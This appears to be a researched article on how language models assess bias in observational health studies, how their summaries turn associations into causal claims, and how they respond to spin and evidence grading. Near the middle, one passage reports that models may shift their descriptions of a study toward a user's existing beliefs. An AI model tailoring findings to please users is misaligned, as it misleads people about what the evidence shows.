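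| GPT | 70.9% to 95.6% | 23.0% overall; 14.3% for selection of participants |

Claude was the clearest case of a model that gave consistent ratings that didn't match the experts'. A team might run it twice, get the same rating and take this as confirmation that the rating is correct. The abstract gives no separate result for confounding.

The test included only ratings on which two expert teams had already agreed, so human disagreement can't explain these scores. A third competent team would presumably have matched those ratings more than 63% of the time. Gemini had the best overall score of the three, at 40.0%.

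The worst-domain rule may explain part of the gap between Gemini's overall score and its scores in its better domains. Suppose a study deserves "low" in all seven domains, and a model has a 10% chance of rating each one too harshly. If the errors are independent, the model has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of making at least one, and a single error makes the overall rating too harsh.

The size of the models' errors is less certain. Wang and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.672 for Gemini's overall ratings, but an ordinary AC1 can't exceed the raw agreement, which was 0.40. Either they used a version that gives partial credit for near misses, or the figure is a mistake. If they used that version, many of Gemini's wrong ratings could have been only one step from the right one.

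### Why another test found over 80% accuracy

In *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*, Xia, Lai and colleagues (2025) reported much better results on 30 cohort studies. ChatGPT-4o gave the correct answer 83.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 83.0% and Moonshot-v1-128k 80.8%. These models are older than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, so improvements in newer models can't explain the difference.

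The form, a modified Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, was easier. Its eight items included whether the study adjusted for other variables and whether its follow-up was adequate. Models seem to do better when the criteria are explicit. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026), Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier research on randomised trials. Models scored above 85% with a checklist that relies on explicit text, but did worse with a more complex tool organised by domain.

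The scoring was also more lenient. The models chose among "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no", but Xia and colleagues counted only whether the answer fell on the "yes" or the "no" side. Adam and colleagues scored the same ratings both by exact answer and by side, which shows the effect of the lenient method. Their models rated 128 observational studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, as low, probably low, probably high or high risk. Two experienced reviewers rated the same studies and then reached a consensus.

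| Compared with the consensus | Same rating | Same side of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 64.5% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 50.7% | 95.6% |
| First human reviewer | 87.5% | 97.9% |
| Second human reviewer | 91.4% | 98.6% |
| Rating everything "low" | 91.8% | 97.5% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts. The consensus was "low" for 924 of 1,007 ratings and "probably low" for another 58, so a reviewer could have outscored both models by rating everything "low" without reading the papers. A high percentage therefore means little without knowing how many flaws the studies had.

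The 83% has the same problem. Xia and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of flawed studies that a model identified as flawed. On the item about participant selection, sensitivity was 55% for ChatGPT-4o, 54% for DeepSeek and 92% for Moonshot. Two other items are relevant to confounding. ChatGPT-4o was right 92% of the time about whether a study had adjusted for other variables, but it caught only 45% of the studies with flaws in how they assessed prognostic factors, the other characteristics that predict the outcome. Moonshot caught 90% of those studies but wrongly faulted a quarter of the sound ones. Each of these figures is based on few cases, since there were only 30 studies.

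The answer key was not independent of the models either. Three experts first rated the studies themselves. They then compared the models' ratings with those in the published reviews, discussed the studies where these differed, and reread the papers before settling the key. An expert who has seen a plausible answer from a model may shift their own rating towards it, which would raise the model's score. Xia and colleagues did not report how often the three experts agreed before this discussion. In their survey, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found that evaluations of this kind seldom include safeguards that outsiders can check. Several members of that team also worked on the cohort test.

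### Models are stricter than reviewers

Adam and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave a harsher rating than the consensus 32.6% of the time and a milder one 2.9% of the time. The main reason for the disagreements was missing information. If a paper did not mention a safeguard, the reviewers tended to assume acceptable practice, whereas the model's written reasons treated the omission as a possible bias. For selective reporting, 52 of the 54 small differences arose because the paper mentioned no plan written in advance. The model also marked studies down for lack of blinding where blinding could hardly have affected the outcome.

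GPT-5-mini was strict, but it was not good at finding the worst problems. The reviewers' consensus put 25 ratings at "probably high" and none at "high". GPT-5-mini placed 15 of those 25 on the high side of the scale, along with about 70 that the reviewers had rated low or probably low. Only about one in six of its ratings on the high side therefore matched the consensus.

Some of the other warnings were nevertheless justified. A specialist reread all 85 cases in which the model and the reviewers' consensus fell on opposite sides of the scale, along with both sets of reasons. She placed the right rating on the reviewers' side in 47 cases and on the model's side in 38. For confounding, she chose the model's side in 9 of 14 cases. The reviewers had evidently been too lenient on some studies. However, she knew which reasons came from the model, and 14 cases are too few to show that models judge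 confounding better than reviewers do.

GPT-5-mini was also inconsistent about confounding. When Adam and colleagues ran it five times on each study, it gave the same confounding rating every time for only 52% of the studies, although it stayed on the same side of the scale for 91%. The human reviewers gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but they rated almost everything "low", so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. The model's kappa against the consensus was 0.20. Both kappas are poor, and there were too few flawed studies to show reliably whether the model or the reviewers were better at recognising flaws.

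The human reviewers helped the models in this test by selecting the passages they worked from. When GPT-5-mini had to find its own passages in the full paper, its exact agreement rose to 74.4%, so finding the evidence does not seem to have been its main difficulty. However, its kappa for the side of the scale was only 0.08.

If reviewers give less weight to studies with poor ratings, a model that marks down almost every study could lead them to miss a real effect. According to *GRADE concept article* (2026), researchers worry that some reviews neglect useful epidemiology because they stress possible bias without assessing how much it matters. Under overly strict rating, Doll and Hill's early studies of smoking would also lose marks for every safeguard they did not mention.

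### Do the detailed answers fit the verdict?

A model might give the right overall rating while contradicting its own answers to the questions behind it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* using RoB 2, the counterpart of ROBINS-I for randomised trials. Reviewers using RoB 2 answer 22 detailed questions, and fixed rules turn their answers into a suggested rating for each of five domains. The overall rating generally matches the worst domain rating.

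Ten models filled in the form for 626 trial results. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the rules on when a question applies 98.88% of the time. But its ratings were consistent from the detailed answers to the overall verdict only 45.13% of the time, and several open models scored nearly 0% on this measure. Huang and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" compounding of errors.

Most of Gemini's drop comes from one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where its rating matched its own detailed answers only 58% of the time. The match rates in the other four domains were 95%, 88%, 97% and 99%. Multiplying all five rates gives about 47%, close to the reported 45%, while leaving out the 58% gives about 81%. The 98.88% and 45.13% figures measure whether the answers were consistent with each other, not whether they were correct. RoB 2 also treats the domain ratings derived from the detailed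 answers as suggestions, so a departure from them is not always an error.

Reviewers make such slips too. In *Efficacy and safety of pembrolizumab*, a review of a cancer drug, the published ROBINS-I table rates two studies "serious" for confounding but gives one an overall rating of "low" and the other "moderate". Software could prevent these contradictions, for both people and models, by calculating the overall rating from the domain ratings, but it would not correct a wrong answer to one of the detailed questions.

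Huang and colleagues also compared the passages that models quoted with the ones that experts had cited in 659 other trials. Even when a model quoted nearly the same passage, its rating was wrong in 19% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. In another 32% to 48% of all cases, the rating was right but the quotation did not match. Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", which is too harsh, because a match required a wording overlap score of at least 0.8 and a model could have found a different passage that supported the same rating.

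### Pairing one reviewer with one model

Two people normally rate each study independently and then resolve their differences. A model could replace the second person, with another human needed only when the first reviewer and the model disagree. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much work this would save, using existing ratings of 112 systematic reviews and 56 randomised trials and five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

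| Task | One human alone | One model alone | Human and model, where they agree | Left for a second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of a review's reporting | 89% | 63% to 70% | 89% to 96% | 25% to 35% |
| Rigour of a review's methods | 89% | 53% to 74% | 91% to 95% | 27% to 30% |
| How closely a trial resembles everyday care | 75% | 38% to 55% | 80% to 86% | 71% to 76% |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy, measured as agreement with the human consensus. The pair's accuracy can't be compared directly with that of a human or a model alone, because it covers only the items on which the human and the model agreed, and those are probably easier. For the rigour of a review's methods, the pair would spare the second reviewer about 70% of the work, but roughly 4% to 7% of all the ratings would be wrong without anyone noticing, because the human and the model had made the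 same mistake. On the third task, the pair disagreed so often that it would save little work.

None of those items concerned an observational study, but the PFAS ratings give a rough idea of the workload for such studies. GPT-5-mini's exact rating differed from the consensus in 36% of cases, so rechecking every difference would be a lot of work. The two ratings fell on opposite sides of the scale in only 8% of cases, and rechecking those changed the side of 38 ratings out of about 1,000. Used this way, the model adds a check after two people have finished and replaces neither of them. Nobody rechecked the ratings on which the model and the reviewers agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain.

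Agai and Robinson were more optimistic in an earlier conference abstract on the same 128 studies, *AI-ASSISTED RISK OF BIAS ASSESSMENT IN OBSERVATIONAL STUDIES* (May 2026). They concluded that the model's reasoning and assessment were similar to a human assessor's. Agai founded and heads PICO Portal, which makes software for systematic reviews. The full article, which Agai and Robinson also co-wrote, appeared in November and concludes that models "are not ready for use as an independent second reviewer".

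All these tests give the model a form that lists what to look for. Peer reviewers, and readers who write to a journal about a flawed paper, have to notice the problem themselves. None of the studies described here compares a model's free-text critique with peer reviews or published letters about the same paper. Writing a critique without a form would be harder, as the hormone studies illustrate. ROBINS-I includes a question on whether follow-up began when treatment began, which points directly to the problem with comparing current users and never-users, but a reader of the Nurses' Health Study in 2000 had no such prompt.

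## Do AI summaries turn associations into causes?

Few people who hear about a health study assess its risk of bias. Most read the abstract or a summary, and chatbots increasingly write the summaries. A summary can get every number right and still mislead by changing the verb. The table shows a real case from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), about women who had had gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. The faithful summary is invented for comparison.

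| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes" |
| Faithful summary | In this study, women who had more of the healthy factors developed type 2 diabetes less often |
| ChatGPT-4o's summary | "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes" |

The word "lowers" implies that changing a habit will protect a woman with this history. It may well do so, but the sentence in the abstract doesn't claim that it will. The healthy-user effect could explain part of the difference.

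If an abstract overstates the evidence, a faithful summary will too, and checking the summary against the abstract won't reveal the problem.

### How causal are the papers themselves?

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 non-randomised studies published between 2010 and 2019 in 18 leading medical and epidemiology journals. Reviewers picked out the sentence in each abstract that linked the exposure to the outcome and rated how strongly it implied a cause. If the abstract recommended an action, they also rated how much the recommendation depended on a causal effect.

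| Implied causality | Linking sentences in 1,170 abstracts | Recommendations in the 400 abstracts that made one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Weak | 34.2% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 33.2% | 42.8% |
| Strong | 18.7% | 33.0% |

"Cause" was the main linking word in only nine abstracts, compared with 535 for "associate" and its variants. But 44.5% of the abstracts that made a recommendation implied more causality in the recommendation than in the finding. In an invented example, "Coffee was associated with fewer strokes, and doctors should encourage patients to drink it", the advice makes sense only if coffee prevents strokes.

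Even specialists find such language hard to judge. Two trained reviewers working independently gave a linking sentence the same rating only 35.1% of the time, and 26 of 47 reviewers thought the word "associate" carries some causal implication. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in a smaller sample of randomised trials from the same journals, so the verb is a poor guide to a study's design.

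A stricter definition gives a lower figure. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, trained a classifier to find plain causal claims, such as "leads to", in the conclusions of medical abstracts. It classed hedged claims, such as "may increase", as correlational and found causal claims in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions. The published version, *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?* (2026), reports 31.7% of 91,933. Both percentages exclude conclusions that make neither kind of claim. With those included, about a quarter of the 118,711 eligible papers in the published version had a causal conclusion.

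Less experienced authors and smaller teams made causal claims more often, even after adjustment for study design, journal and topic. Wang and Yu conclude that authors' backgrounds affect word choice, as well as the strength of the evidence. Their conclusion is a hedged causal claim based on observational data, and they did not measure how strong each study's evidence was.

The largest count of causal language covers social science. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They analysed 194,631 articles based on cross-sectional data, which are collected at one point in time and usually can't show which of two things came first. An average of 46% used causal language in the title or abstract, and the yearly rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in Marginal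 Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*. The team chose the designs least able to support a causal claim, so the figure does not apply to cohort studies in medicine.

The two projects found opposite patterns in prestigious journals. In the Pennsylvania data, 54.4% of abstracts in the higher-ranked journals used causal language, compared with 43.3% in the lower-ranked ones, according to the news site Silicon Canals. In Wang and Yu's medical data, higher-ranked journals used it less. One plausible reason is that several leading medical journals restrict such language.

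### Should observational studies use causal words?

JAMA and its sister journals allow cause-and-effect language only for randomised trials and controlled laboratory experiments. AMA Style Insider's *The Use of Cause-and-Effect Language in the JAMA Network Journals* explains that authors may still argue in their Discussion section that an association might be causal. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also bars causal language in observational studies, according to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*. Such a rule is easy to apply and keeps journals from presenting a finding like the one about hormones and heart attacks to doctors as an established benefit.

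Miguel Hernán, who led the reanalysis of the nurses' hormone data, criticized this practice in a 2018 article on "the C-word". In its title, he called the approved phrases "scientific euphemisms". He argued that the question was causal all along and that the wording hides it. Raw rates are enough to show whether hormone users have fewer heart attacks, so adjusting for smoking and weight makes sense only if researchers want to know what the hormones do. If a paper never states that causal question, readers can't check whether the researchers adjusted for the right things.

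Haber and colleagues largely agree. They found that 80% of the articles they read in full discussed how the exposure might affect the outcome, but only 3.8% presented a formal causal model. They argue that when a study implies a cause without stating it, its causal methods escape criticism. They would rather have authors state the causal question and the assumptions behind the answer than have editors control which verbs authors use.

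Some medical journals are becoming more open to causal claims from observational studies. In JAMA, Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo (2024) wrote in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* that a well-conducted observational study may support a causal interpretation if strong assumptions hold. The BMJ now decides case by case, according to *Improving causal inference research in general medical journals* (Feeney, Islam and Kurth, 2026). That editorial supports new guidance by Labrecque and Kezios, under which researchers with a causal question report a causal estimate and its assumptions. An invented example is "We estimate that the drug prevents two deaths per 100 patients, provided that we measured every important confounder". A faithful summary of that sentence would use a causal verb and keep the condition.

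Experiments with readers give some support to each side. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) reports a study at Arizona State University in which people agreed at similar rates that Tylenol (paracetamol) in pregnancy "causes" autism, "increases risk" of it or has "a mere link" with it. College graduates, however, were less likely to accept "causes". In *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, readers rated a study's design more highly when its abstract used ambiguous statistical language than when it used plain causal language. They also considered its policy recommendations at least as well supported with the ambiguous wording, though only a causal effect would justify them.

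The Pennsylvania team gave 1,105 American graduates one abstract each and asked whether the study provided causal evidence. Removing the causal wording and adding a note that the design could not establish causation each reduced agreement, but on average readers still leaned towards "yes". The team also asked whether changing the first factor would change the second, and neither change to the text made a detectable difference to the answers. Careful wording therefore seems to help readers describe a study more accurately, but there is little sign that it changes what they expect to happen if they act on it.

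### What the largest test of summaries measured

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on scientific and medical texts, the older ones first collected in 2024 and the newer ones in March 2025. All of them now have successors. The researchers collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles, and checked whether each summary drew a broader conclusion than the original. They counted three kinds of broadening:

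- Dropping a quantity. "23% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve", a form that linguists call a generic.
- Moving from the past tense to the present, so that a result in one sample reads as a standing truth.
- Turning a finding into advice.

The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion by these rules. The accuracy prompt asked the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

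| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, simple prompt | With the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

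The accuracy prompt made broad conclusions more likely for every model tested with it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, it raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.90, with an interval of 1.11 to 3.26. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that this is untested. Another possibility is that nothing in a model's training marks changing "was associated with a lower risk" to "lowers" as an inaccuracy, so the model may make that change even when it follows the instruction completely. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

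The paper recommends Claude for summarising because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice that of the abstracts, and with only 100 abstracts a real difference could easily miss statistical significance.

For 100 full medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly broader than the articles, but the expert summaries were not. The paper describes these models' summaries as nearly five times more likely than the experts' to contain broad generalisations, but that figure is an odds ratio (4.85), which exaggerates differences between common events. For example, LLaMA 3.3 has an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, although the percentages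 being compared, 89% and 20%, differ by a factor of only about four and a half. If 40% of the expert summaries were broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries were, which is less than twice as many.

None of the three kinds of broadening is the same as turning an association into a cause. In one of the paper's examples, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with less cancer. The change of tense counts as an overgeneralisation, but it doesn't make the causal claim any stronger. The diabetes summary also counts because it uses the present tense, and it would still have counted if ChatGPT-4o had kept the word "associated".

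Changes in tense account for the whole result among the four older models, the only ones with a published breakdown. In every condition, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present. Advice had almost no effect on the result. With the simple prompt, each model added advice to three to six of its 200 summaries and removed it from four to ten.

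The psychologist Matt Grawitch makes a related criticism in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. He argues that the study measures how faithful a summary is to a text, and can't distinguish exaggeration from the ordinary inferences that scientists draw in their own Discussion sections. He adds that abstracts are unusually guarded and that people expect a summary to explain what a result means. Grawitch also ran the study's three prompts on its own text, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this an anecdote, which is fair because he tested only one article.

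Peters and Chin-Yee had anticipated part of this. They accept that some broad statements are justified, but hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original. The *Journal Watch* comparison also supports them, since it shows that summaries can be useful to doctors without being broader than the article. But Grawitch is right that a claim in the present tense, such as "Aspirin reduces fever", isn't necessarily an exaggeration.

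His objection is weaker for causal verbs. When a paper reports only an association because its design can't support a causal claim, a model that has read only that paper has no further evidence to justify writing "lowers". Generic sentences may also mislead the public more than scientists realise. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues compared reactions to statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" (*Generics in science communication*, 2025). Laypeople thought these statements more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still.

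### Summaries that add a cause

Direct evidence comes from the second half of the Pennsylvania study. After reading their abstract, participants summarized its findings in their own words. The researchers had GPT-4.1 summarize the same materials, and software coded all the summaries for causal claims.

| Material | Causal summaries by people | Causal summaries by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
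| Original plus a note on the limits of the design | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original plus the note and critical feedback labelled "AI" | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Abstract rewritten in associational language | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The last row is evidence that GPT-4.1 distorts what it reads, because the rewritten abstracts made no causal claim and GPT-4.1 added one in nine out of ten summaries. Half of the people also added one. The first row is not evidence of distortion, since a faithful summary of a causal abstract is causal. The team warns against using these figures to rank models against people because the two experiments answer different questions.

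People responded most to the rewrite, which removed causal words. The note spelled out what the design could not show, but on its own it produced no statistically significant reduction in their causal claims. GPT-4.1 barely responded to the rewrite, but its causal claims fell by more than half with the note. It could evidently use that information when given it, but seldom applied it unprompted.

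A follow-up tested GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, alongside GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model summarised 100 of the social science articles under four prompts. All five made more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts did, both when asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level and when asked for the real-world significance of the findings. These are ordinary requests from people without scientific training, who may also be the least likely to notice the change. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made no detectable difference, although the full text describes the study's methods.

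A prompt that asked for caution reduced causal language to an average of 5.0% of summaries. Silicon Canals, citing the paper's main text, reports that GPT-4.1 was the only model that did not improve. *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, the Annenberg School for Communication's own account of the study, adds that some prompts led to fewer overstatements than the abstracts contained.

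This success doesn't contradict the failure of the accuracy prompt, because the two studies used different models and counted different things. The request for caution was also more specific, since it concerned how strongly to state a finding, while a warning against inaccuracies could mean almost anything. Testing both prompts on the same models, with the same scoring, would settle whether the wording matters.

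The 5.0% figure also doesn't show whether the models could tell association from causation or simply avoided causal language. Every article in the test was cross-sectional, so a model that hedged every claim would have scored perfectly. Adding randomised trials would help test this, because a causal summary of a trial is often correct. The summary "clofibrate was associated with no reduction in deaths", for example, would obscure the fact that researchers had assigned the drug at random.

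Models can also shift their descriptions of a paper towards the user's attitudes and beliefs, according to *Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania web page about the same group's project. Someone convinced that social media harms teenagers could then get a more causal account of a study than a sceptic would. The page gives no numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear.

### Spin in trial abstracts

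A randomised trial can support a causal claim, but its abstract can still overstate the result, often by stressing a favourable secondary finding when the main one was not statistically significant. Researchers call this spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 30 cancer trial abstracts with spin, each paired with a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove it. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small medical models. The commercial models are all now old.

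In one pair, a breast cancer drug had a hazard ratio of 0.92 for disease progression, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.14. The original conclusion was that the drug was "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the neutral rewrite was that it was "not more effective". The rewrite is also a little too confident, because the interval is compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

The models correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Yun and colleagues then had each model rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In an earlier experiment, cancer specialists had rated this 0.71 points higher after reading the version with spin. The difference was larger for all 22 models, including those that were good at detecting spin.

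The spin also carried over into simplified summaries. The models rewrote all the abstracts for a ten-year-old's reading level, and three of the models then rated the treatments from these summaries. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The size of this gap depended mainly on which model did the rating, so it partly reflects how susceptible the rating models were to spin. No people rated the summaries. Yun and colleagues also found that suitable prompts can reduce the effect.

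These results concern exaggerated benefits in trials, not confounding, but they are relevant to observational research because a model that can identify an overstatement when asked about it may still be influenced by it when doing another task. Similarly, GPT-4.1 used a warning about study design when given one but rarely added its own.

### Models as detectors of exaggeration

Detecting causal wording is easier than avoiding it. Wang and Yu's classifier, trained on 3,061 labelled sentences, had an average F1 score of 0.89 out of 1 across causal, correlational and other sentences. They cite two comparisons in which it did better than ChatGPT models, but those date from 2023 and 2024. The Pennsylvania team had GPT-4o label a sample of articles, checked the labels against experts' judgments, and used them to train a smaller model that could process the whole collection. GPT-4o's causal labels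 were mostly right, but it missed some causal claims, so the 46% may be slightly too low.

One journal in the collection, the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media*, allows a rough check of the software because it forbids causal claims. The software still found causal claims in 12.9% of the journal's articles. Some of those articles probably do make causal claims despite the rule, and the software probably flagged others by mistake.

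High scores also depend on a narrow definition of the task. A program can learn clear signals from a scheme that lists "leads to" as causal and "linked with" as correlational. Haber and colleagues asked trained reviewers to judge what a sentence implies overall. That would be much harder for a program to learn, because the reviewers often disagreed.

The detector has to identify the study's design as well as the causal verb, because "the drug reduced deaths" is a fair report of a good trial but an overstatement of a comparison between users and non-users. The Pennsylvania team selected articles by keywords and then filtered out stronger designs. When two of its members checked a sample from prestigious journals by hand, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional.

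## When models combine many studies, do they discount the weak ones?

A single paper rarely determines whether a health claim should be stated as causal. Dozens of studies may address the same question with different designs and conflicting results. Systematic reviewers pool the results where they can, then judge how much confidence the pooled result deserves. They discount weak studies mainly when making that judgment, because the pooling calculation does not account for bias.

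### How reviewers rate the certainty of evidence

Most reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists five reasons for lowering the rating.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Most of the studies failed to measure an important confounder |
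| Inconsistency | Some studies find a benefit and others find harm |
| Indirectness | The question is about healthy women, but the studies recruited heart patients |
| Imprecision | The interval runs from a large benefit to a large harm |
| Publication bias | All the studies are small, and the drug's maker paid for them |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a certainty rating of "high", and evidence from observational studies starts at "low". *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because residual confounding is always possible without randomisation. If the observational studies have further flaws, the rating drops to "very low". Complications that only treated people can have are an exception. One study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. This counts as high-certainty evidence even without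 a comparison group, because bowels hardly ever perforate spontaneously in any given month.

Reviewers can also raise the rating. If a sound set of observational studies finds a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5, they consider adding one level. If the ratio is above 5 or below 0.2, they consider adding two, because very few confounders are strong enough to produce such ratios. To explain away a ratio of 2, a confounder would need a risk ratio of about 3.4 (the E-value) with both the exposure and the outcome. For a ratio of 5, it would need about 9.5. The ratio for smoking and lung cancer is well above 5. The Nurses' Health Study found a ratio of 0.61 for hormones and heart disease, which isn't below 0.5, so the evidence from its 70,533 women would have stayed at "low" at best.

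Reviewers can also raise the rating when risk rises with dose, but this pattern can mislead them. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. The actual cause was smoking, because smokers drank more coffee and the heaviest smokers drank the most. Reviewers have to know the subject well enough to suspect that smoking explains the pattern.

GRADE also has a rule for combining sound and weak studies. If the sound ones carry a fair share of the weight and disagree with the rest, reviewers use only the sound ones. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of steroids for pneumonia. Six trials at high risk of bias found that steroids shortened the hospital stay by 4.4 days, but three at low risk found a reduction of 1.0 day, so the reviewers reported the 1.0-day reduction.

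Some reviewers start all evidence at "high" and then lower the rating for confounding, as judged with ROBINS-I. *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest*, a review of two heart drugs, takes this approach. It should lead to the same final rating as starting observational studies lower. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that critics also dispute whether trials should always start with a higher rating than observational studies.

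### Ten studies with the same confounder

The standard way to pool studies is to weight each one by its precision. For each study, the analyst takes the logarithm of the risk ratio and the standard error (SE) of that logarithm, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance. The study's weight is 1/SE², and the pooled standard error is one divided by the square root of the summed weights. Pooling ten equally precise studies therefore gives a standard error about 3.2 (√10) times smaller than that of a single study.

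Suppose ten teams study the useless vitamin from the earlier example. Each compares 100 users with 100 non-users and adjusts for nothing. For simplicity, assume every team counts 7 deaths among users and 13 among non-users.

| Studies pooled | People in each group | Pooled ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.54 | 0.22 to 1.29 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.59 |

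The true ratio is 1. A single study is too small to rule that out, but ten studies together do, and a hundred do so more firmly. The studies also agree perfectly, so a check for inconsistency would find nothing wrong.

Adding a good trial to the pool doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a trial assigns 500 people to the vitamin and 500 to placebo, and 50 die in each group. Its ratio is 1, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.45. Pooled with the ten observational studies, it gets 36% of the weight, and the combined ratio is 0.67, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.84, so the vitamin still appears to save lives. Under Guyatt and colleagues' version of GRADE, reviewers avoid this by using observational studies only when trials don't exist or leave the certainty low or very low.

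A review can produce a precise estimate from evidence of low certainty. *The association between e-cigarette use and dyslipidemia* pools six observational studies with 18,614 participants. E-cigarette users had 0.91 mg/dL less HDL, the "good" cholesterol, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.40. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence "very low". The comparison was unadjusted, and many e-cigarette users also smoke or used to.

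### Matching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

MedEvidence is the best-known test of whether models weigh studies as reviewers do. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues presented it in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (May 2025). It has 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation known for its careful methods. One question is whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do. The models received the studies behind each conclusion, as abstracts or full articles, and had to answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

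Of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Always answering "no difference" would have scored about 33%, based on the label counts in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026), a later study that reused the questions. Models trained further on medical text did no better than their general-purpose versions and often did worse. All of these models now have successors, but the successors' scores are hard to find. Polzak and colleagues did not have other experts answer the questions, so it's unclear how well a person with only the same abstracts would do.

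The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty that the Cochrane reviewers had assigned to the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism toward low-quality findings. That may be true, but the association is confounded by which answer is correct. When certainty is very low, the correct answer is more often "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data", and models seldom chose "uncertain effect" whatever the question. Comparing accuracy only among questions with the same correct answer would help to separate the two explanations.

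Another result offered as evidence of poor scepticism is partly circular. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% on questions where all the sources agreed with the review's answer and 41% where none did. But the researchers measured agreement by having DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one source at a time, so the 92% is for questions the model had already answered correctly from every source individually.

The failure on uncertain answers is more convincing. Every model did poorly on these questions, and the better ones often confused "uncertain effect" with "no difference". The distinction matters because a study can miss a real difference if it is too small or flawed. In one example, schools tested pupils daily instead of sending them home for ten days after contact with a COVID-19 case. The rate of confirmed infections with symptoms was 0.96 times as high with daily testing, but the confidence interval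 ran from 0.75 to 1.22. The reviewers called the effect on all infections uncertain because of that imprecision and because many staff test results were missing. All 24 models got this question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem.

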